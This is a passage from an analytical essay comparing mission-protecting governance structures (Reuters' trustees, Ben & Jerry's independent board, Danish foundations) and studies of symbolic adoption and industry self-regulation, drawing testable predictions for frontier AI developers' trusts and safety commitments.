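The trustees instead waived the ownership limit for Woodbridge, which promised to use its own votes in support of the principles, and the merger closed in April 2008. They had some good reasons. Reuters was competing with Bloomberg, a richer rival, and a weak agency might not have stayed independent for long. The trustees also kept a founders share in the merged company. But the principle they waived, the ban on a single controlling owner, was the only one that a court could have measured precisely.

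The founders share has had some effect. Thomson needed the trustees' consent, so it had to bargain with them, and the newsroom has kept both the principles and a body of trustees. The newsroom also has contractual funding. When Thomson Reuters sold a majority of its financial data business to investors led by Blackstone in 2018, the buyers agreed that the business would pay Reuters News at least $325 million a year for thirty years. That contract probably does more for the newsroom from day to day than the founders share.

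Reuters' trustees can stop a takeover but do not choose a majority of the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect directors but cannot block a sale on their own. Reuters' trustees were guarding against an owner who might interfere with the news. Any interference would soon have become public, because hundreds of journalists would have complained. The trustees never had to decide whether a particular product was safe to release.

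### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, according to Legal Newsline's *Parent company of Ben & Jerry's defeats class action over Israel boycott*. Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on political subjects since 1978, and Unilever won the sale partly by promising that it could keep doing so.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the side now suing the owners, sets out the main terms. An independent board would have "primary responsibility" for the social mission and brand integrity. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing its ingredients, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Unilever could appoint only one director. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if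 a majority of the others asked in writing. Unilever's chief counsel at the time was confident that the arrangement would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

This board had more formal power than most mission bodies, and it used that power, which few others have done. According to the plaintiffs, it prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These disputes cost Unilever relatively little, and it tolerated them for two decades.

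In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Investors sued officers of its parent company, Unilever, for allegedly misleading them about the decision, but a judge dismissed the case. BakeryandSnacks' *Unilever slams Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (2025) reported Unilever's complaint that the controversy had shut it out of contracts with American state agencies. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's rights in the region without the consent of Ben & Jerry's independent board. The directors sued, and Unilever settled that December by promising to respect their authority and to pay for charitable work, including $20 million to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

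The settlement held for less than two years. In November 2024 the independent board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements on Gaza and, later, criticism of President Trump. The board also accused Unilever of forcing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with it. Unilever denies censoring the brand and says Stever resigned. It also argues that the mission must stay nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

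Control of Ben & Jerry's board changed hands in December 2025. Unilever had just spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and Magnum introduced bylaws that changed who could be a director. One rule set a nine-year limit that counted time already served, which ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had ties to Magnum and Unilever. The plaintiffs say Magnum also refused to seat a successor the independent directors had chosen.

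Magnum changed the qualifications for independent directors rather than claiming a right to dismiss them. The merger agreement protected the directors from removal, but whether it also protected them from a new eligibility rule is now a question for the court.

A Magnum spokesperson told VermontBiz that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and that the refreshed board would have an independent majority (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and unprofessional behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Self-appointing guardians can behave badly, and a nine-year limit is a reasonable rule in general, but this one is harder to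 see as routine because it took effect during a lawsuit and removed the people who brought it.

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing for the company.

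The plaintiffs had argued that this reading makes the board's rights depend on Unilever policing itself. The judge acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but applied the contract as written. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments continue.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled it would replace its charitable foundation entirely. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, which its spokesperson disputed (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). By 1 December the foundation was saying it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called that a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns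 against the owner*).

So far the dispute does not seem to have hurt sales. Brady puts the brand's growth at 9 percent for the year to date and its revenue at more than $1 billion. Some Magnum shareholders, worried about the brand's value, have asked how the company will preserve the board's independence, but customers have not forced the company to act.

Three weaknesses mattered here. The guardians' rights were in a contract, which the judge read as giving them no way to enforce most of those rights on the company's behalf. The owner held all the stock and could rewrite the bylaws. The owner also funded the foundation that had joined the guardians in court.

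Anthropic's trustees are better placed on the first two points. They hold a share, and Delaware lets any stockholder ask a court to decide who the rightful directors are. Investors also cannot rewrite Anthropic's charter on their own. But the Ben & Jerry's dispute suggests that people can weaken a mission body without abolishing it, by fighting over who is eligible to serve. One of Anthropic's board seats already depends on the nominating committee's consent.

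### Danish foundations

In Denmark, a founder can permanently give a controlling stake in a company to a foundation, which has no owners. The foundation's board votes the shares according to the founder's deed and usually spends the dividends on science, culture or other charitable causes. Such foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and Carlsberg. A state agency supervises these foundations and can remove board members who fail in their duties, so enforcement does not depend on investors.

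Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundations keep their stakes longer than other owners and replace managers less often, and that the companies they own borrow less and survive longer. In Thomsen's comparisons, these companies have also been about as profitable as similar companies with other owners.

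These findings are the best evidence that mission bodies can last, but they may overstate the effect of the form. Founders tend to give away companies that are already successful, which probably explains some of the extra survival. Long survival also doesn't show that a company has kept its mission. Most Danish foundations want their company to prosper and their charities to receive dividends, and these aims rarely conflict.

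Carlsberg's case is closer to the situation of an AI developer. Until 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation had to own a majority of the brewer's shares. It then changed its rules to require only a majority of the votes, and in 2008 Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for a large takeover. The foundation gave up the ownership requirement so that the company could compete, but it kept control.

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital but some 77 percent of the votes, used its control to change the company's board. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted to replace more of the board, and sooner, than the directors did. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. No AI mission body has shown that it can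 replace a board as decisively, but the foundation did so to make the company compete harder.

### Would these devices survive an expensive race?

The table compares the cases. "Guardians" are the people responsible for the mission.

| | Who chose the guardians | Who paid | Who could enforce the mission | Was the power used? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed PBCs | Stockholders | The company | Stockholders with large enough holdings | No known suit over a mission | Veeva, Lemonade and Warby Parker kept the form |
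| Etsy's certification | B Lab, from outside | Etsy, through fees | Nobody; B Lab could only withdraw the label | No | Lapsed in 2017 |
| Reuters | Mainly the trustees | The company | Trustees, by voting the founders share | To approve an exception, not to block | Principles survived; the ban on a controlling owner did not |
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent directors | The owner | The directors, on a few points only | Often | The owner replaced the board |
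| Novo Nordisk | Mainly the foundation's board | Dividends | The foundation, by voting; a state supervisor | Yes, in 2025 | The foundation kept control |

None of these companies has had to raise money nearly as fast as a frontier developer. Ortutay notes that the other listed PBCs are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Danish foundations have often kept control by paying for their companies' growth out of profits, which Anthropic could not do with about $900 billion of commitments to meet.

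When expensive competition or a takeover put pressure on a mission body, it gave up a financial or ownership limit but kept its votes. Reuters' trustees waived the ownership cap, and Carlsberg's foundation dropped its ownership requirement. OpenAI's restructuring similarly removed the caps on investors' returns but kept the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. Votes are easier to leave in place because they cost investors nothing until somebody uses them against a profitable plan. Ben & Jerry's is an example of the conflict that can follow when somebody does.

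The larger danger in AI may be the guardians' argument for giving way. Reuters' trustees could reasonably say that an agency too weak to compete would not serve its principles for long. At every release, a trustee at Anthropic could say the same about a developer that falls behind the frontier. Developers can still make small concessions to caution. Brady reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Brady attributed the announcement to Dario Amodei and did not mention the trust.

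A financial stake affects how guardians see such choices. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake is close to that of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in its own company, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation removed a board it thought was moving too slowly. Anthropic's trustees, like those at Reuters, have no stake to protect, but the Reuters trustees still approved the merger.

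## What happened when other fields adopted practices for legitimacy?

The Reuters and Ben & Jerry's cases each involved one set of guardians, one owner and one crisis, so luck and personality may explain much of what happened. Other researchers have tested the theory on hundreds or thousands of organisations at a time, asking whether late adopters copy more than early ones, how often companies adopt a policy and then neglect it, and when a voluntary code changes what its members do.

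### Early and late adopters

In 1983, the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of civil-service reform in American cities. Politicians in most cities had long given public jobs to their supporters. Civil-service rules replaced that patronage with examinations and protection from dismissal. Tolbert and Zucker followed 167 cities from 1880 to 1935 to see whether characteristics such as size and share of immigrants predicted when a city adopted the rules.

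Where a state required civil service rules, its cities adopted them quickly, regardless of their characteristics. Elsewhere the reform took decades to spread. Before about 1915, the adopters were mostly cities with problems that the reform might solve. After that, a city's characteristics predicted adoption less and less. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the rules had by then come to be seen as part of a proper city government, so cities adopted them whether or not they had those problems.

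Tolbert and Zucker did not measure legitimacy, however. They inferred its influence from the weakening of other explanations, which might have weakened anyway as the cities that most needed reform adopted it, leaving a group that was more alike. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analysed 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that state law and local features, such as size, immigrant population and the length of officials' terms, largely determined when and where reform came. Ordinary politics may therefore have mattered for longer than they thought. Anzia and Trounstine, in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, point out that city employees stood to gain protected jobs and could press for them, an interest most scholars had ignored.

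*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined survey answers and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals that were deciding whether and how to use total quality management, a method of improving work by measuring it and involving the staff who do it. Early adopters changed the method to suit themselves and became more efficient, while later ones took the standard version and gained legitimacy instead. Two hospitals could therefore truthfully report the same programme when only one had fitted it to its own work.

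The hospitals chose when to adopt, which weakens the causal claim. A well-run hospital might adopt early, adapt the method carefully and be efficient, even if adapting the method did not cause the efficiency. Kennedy and Fiss (2009) also studied quality management in American hospitals in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*. They doubt the view that early adopters act for economic reasons and late adopters for social ones. They argue that both groups respond to how they interpret the decision, and that economic and social motives work together.

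### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not finish

In a share buyback, a company buys its own stock, which returns cash to its stockholders. American investors in the 1980s wanted proof that managers would not waste spare cash on empire-building, and a buyback plan looked like proof. A company's share price usually rises when it announces that its board has approved buying a number of shares, but the plan does not oblige the company to buy any.

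In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) examined 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. For each year after adoption, they calculated the fraction of the shares available under the plan that the company bought. They also built an index of the chief executive's power over the board, which rose if the chief executive had served longer than the directors, was in office when the directors joined, chaired the board, or faced directors who owned little stock.

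In an average year, a company with a buyback plan bought about 9 percent of the shares it could have bought. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought less, even after Westphal and Zajac allowed for cash flow, debt and performance. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had neglected their own plans. Many of these companies had earlier adopted long-term pay plans meant to tie the chief executive's income to the share price, and 54 percent of such plans had never granted any shares. Companies that had left a pay plan unused were more likely to leave a buyback unfinished.

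Westphal and Zajac describe their support for the theory as strong, but the effect of power is small. Raising the index by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average chief executive and a clearly powerful one, lowered yearly purchases by

0.004 × 1.06 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points, against the average of 9. Nor could they observe motives. A company might stop buying because its shares had become expensive or because it had found a better use for the money. In *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry said that plans which companies never meant to pursue do exist but are rare, and that most have sound economic reasons behind them. An unfinished buyback is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

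Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that stockholders welcomed executive pay plans even when companies did not use them. Adopting a plan also made stronger reforms less likely, which protected the chief executives the plans were supposed to restrain. In the buyback study, companies completed less of their buyback plans when pension funds and other institutions held more of their stock. Westphal and Zajac suggest that investors too large to sell easily may settle for the formal signs of good governance.

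Disclosure seems to have helped. From January 2004, American regulators made companies report their share repurchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than earlier ones. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that companies had more cash in 2004, but the result fits the idea that companies neglect their programmes when nobody is checking.

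### The chemical industry's voluntary code

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. People did not distinguish between companies, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

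Responsible Care called for practices such as a waste-reduction programme but did not set how much waste companies had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no company for falling short in the programme's first decade.

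This made the code a good test of institutional isomorphism. Some scholars expected it to work without punishment, through the pressures DiMaggio and Powell had described: embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the copying of good practice. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and skip the effort. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested these predictions with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of its size and industry.

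Large, well-known firms were more likely to join the code, but so were firms that polluted more than others like them, so membership was not a sign of cleanliness. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the difference disappeared, but few companies joined or left during those years, so that comparison rested on little data. Neither comparison gave evidence that the code had helped.

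The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its weighted emissions by nearly half. Firms outside the code improved faster after 1990, while its members continued to improve at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined, an effect its sponsors are unlikely to have intended. They also say a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by hiding differences that outsiders could otherwise have used to identify the worst firms.

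Their models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members might also have appeared to pollute more because they reported more honestly, and the data do not cover accidents or workers' safety. Later work has mostly supported their findings, though. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for firms choosing whether to join. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), they too found higher emissions at members' plants.

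The association eventually added the outside checks it had lacked, and from 2005 every member of Responsible Care needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says programmes that work have impartial evaluation, often by third parties, along with pressure from governments or campaigners and a forum for changing the rules. A 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues reported lower emissions after certification, but emissions had already been falling and did not fall faster. The published study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. Outside audits are apparently not enough when a bad result has few consequences.

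### What gave nuclear self-regulation its force

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 put the American nuclear industry in a similar position, and the industry's response worked much better. Within the year, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed well over a hundred people for his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. It describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the transformation that followed.

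The title is the industry's own phrase. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, so each company depended on the safety of its worst competitor. The companies also depended on each other financially. Devanney, who has little respect for the official regulator, points out in a polemical blog post, *Why is INPO far more effective*, that under a federal liability law the plants in effect insured one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO could hardly have bought insurance.

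INPO sent experienced plant operators as inspectors. Every year, according to the trade publication Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it gathered the chief executives in a closed session and showed them a ranking of their plants from best to worst. The chemical executives also met to discuss laggards, so embarrassment alone cannot explain the difference. INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

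INPO's share of the credit is open to dispute. Every American plant was under the same influences, so Rees had no comparison group, and he relied heavily on the memories of people in the industry. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives a rival account, in which the safety culture began with protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and grew because the accident brought more rules and stricter enforcement. Both accounts could be true if INPO worked because companies feared the NRC, but in that case self-regulation was a way of applying government pressure and would have achieved much less by itself.

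In the subtitle of the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, asked why nobody could replicate the model. The table compares the two industries with frontier AI on the conditions that seem to have mattered.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 130 to 160 | Fewer | About fifteen |
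| Who inspected them | The companies themselves | INPO's teams of plant operators | The companies, plus evaluators they invite |
| Who could punish a laggard | The association, which never expelled one | The NRC, which could close a plant | States, mainly for failures to report |
| Who paid for a member's accident | That company, though all lost reputation | All plant owners | That company, though all lose reputation |
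| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because of economic regulation | Very strong |

INPO was manageable because it had few members, and frontier AI also has few developers. On the other conditions, frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry. Competition may be the hardest of these conditions to change. A utility that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor, but an AI developer that delays a model might.

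### A symbol that became real

Most of this research examines whether organisations practise what they have adopted at only one stage. András Tilcsik's 2010 study followed a government agency in a post-communist country for long enough to record a change in whether it did so. The agency had adopted a formal, rule-based way of allocating its budget because outsiders expected one. At first, its managers kept dividing the money by their own judgement and used the formal system for show.

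To keep up the appearance of using the system, the agency had to hire staff who understood it. The new staff had trained in this way of working and believed in it. As more of them joined and were promoted, and the older officials left, the agency began to allocate money by the formal rules, which ended the decoupling.

This was one agency in a country whose whole administrative class was changing, so younger officials might have reformed the budget without the earlier pretence. But the mechanism is plausible, and it fits Meyer and Rowan's remark that people often work to make an organisation match its public image. It is also a reason to ask who fills the jobs that a mission structure creates, and whether those people go on to run anything.

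### Colleges that broke the rules and prospered

*Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) found little support for the theory in American higher education. It tracked 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986. These colleges strongly agreed that their purpose was broad education, not job training, but students increasingly wanted degrees that led to jobs. If legitimacy governed what colleges did, they should have kept the traditional curriculum, or at least copied the most admired colleges, which mostly kept it.

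Many colleges added business and other vocational programmes instead. Local economic conditions and changes in what students wanted predicted which colleges did so. The colleges grew less alike over the period and generally did not imitate the prestigious ones. Those that broke with the norm did not suffer for it in enrolment or survival, and often did better.

The colleges may have exchanged one norm for another, since vocational degrees were becoming respectable in those years. But an argument that counts both following and breaking a norm as conformity cannot be tested. A simpler reading is that organisations follow a norm until their income depends on breaking it. This is consistent with Powell's own limit on the theory, that competition takes over from norms where it is fierce.

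### Predictions for AI developers

None of these results transfers directly, because there are too few frontier developers to repeat the studies. Five have held the PBC label. Suppose two of them had designed their own arrangements, the other three had taken the standard version, and the two designers had also been the first two adopters. That would match the hospital study perfectly. But two companies out of five can fall in

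5! ÷ (2! × 3!) = 10

different positions in the order, so chance alone would produce the perfect match one time in ten. No other way of dividing five companies gives a rarer result. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty before they take a pattern seriously, and five adopters cannot reach that however neatly they line up.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with a mission body, were the first and the last to adopt the label, so there is no clear relationship between having a mission body and when a developer adopted it.

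One company makes many decisions about promises, reports, appointments and releases, so counting decisions is more promising. Each prediction below comes from one of the studies and is listed with the evidence that would count against it.

| Result elsewhere | Prediction for frontier developers | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Late adopters take the standard version | Developers that become PBCs from 2027 on will have generic charters and no mission body | Several new adopters design trusts or similar bodies |
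| Legal requirements spread a practice faster than example does | By the end of 2028, developers' safety frameworks will have grown more alike, and their charters will not | Frameworks stay as varied as before the state laws |
| Powerful chief executives leave policies unfinished | Developers whose chief executive controls the board will keep fewer of their measurable promises | They keep as many as other developers |
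| Compulsory reporting raises completion | Developers will keep more of the promises on which they must report publicly | Reporting makes no difference |
| A code without penalties does not speed up improvement | PBCs' grades in the AI Safety Index will rise no faster than those of ordinary corporations | PBCs gain steadily over several editions |
| Staff hired to run a structure make it real | Mission bodies with full-time staff will change more decisions than those without | Staffed bodies never visibly change one |
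| Breaking a norm costs little when customers do not care | The next developer to weaken its mission structure will raise money within a year on terms no worse than before | Investors or many staff leave and give the change as their reason |

xAI's missing benefit report and its 2024 funding round fit two of these predictions, but both were known beforehand, so they cannot confirm them. A fair test would list the developers' public promises now, with dates and amounts, and score them later.

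Westphal and Zajac's index would need changing before it could be used for AI developers. It counts directors who joined after the chief executive as a weak check, on the assumption that chief executives choose their own directors. At Anthropic, nearly every director joined after Dario Amodei, but the trustees chose several of them. A better measure would be the number of directors whom the chief executive and the other founders could neither appoint nor block.

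The finding that symbolic reforms keep stronger ones away is the most worrying for policy, but so far the public evidence is against this happening with frontier AI developers. California's and New York's laws on these developers don't treat a company more leniently because of its legal form. A better test will be whether a developer cites its trust or foundation as a reason against outside control when a legislature considers imposing it.

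Other results do not carry over to AI companies at all. Cities rarely dropped civil-service rules once they had them, but a city has no investors to satisfy and cannot be acquired. The hospital study compared costs to show that a customised programme worked better, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a customised trust makes an AI company safer.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law had required individual factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before the code began. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of those industries for now. California receives reports of serious safety incidents, but a developer can take large risks for years without an incident.
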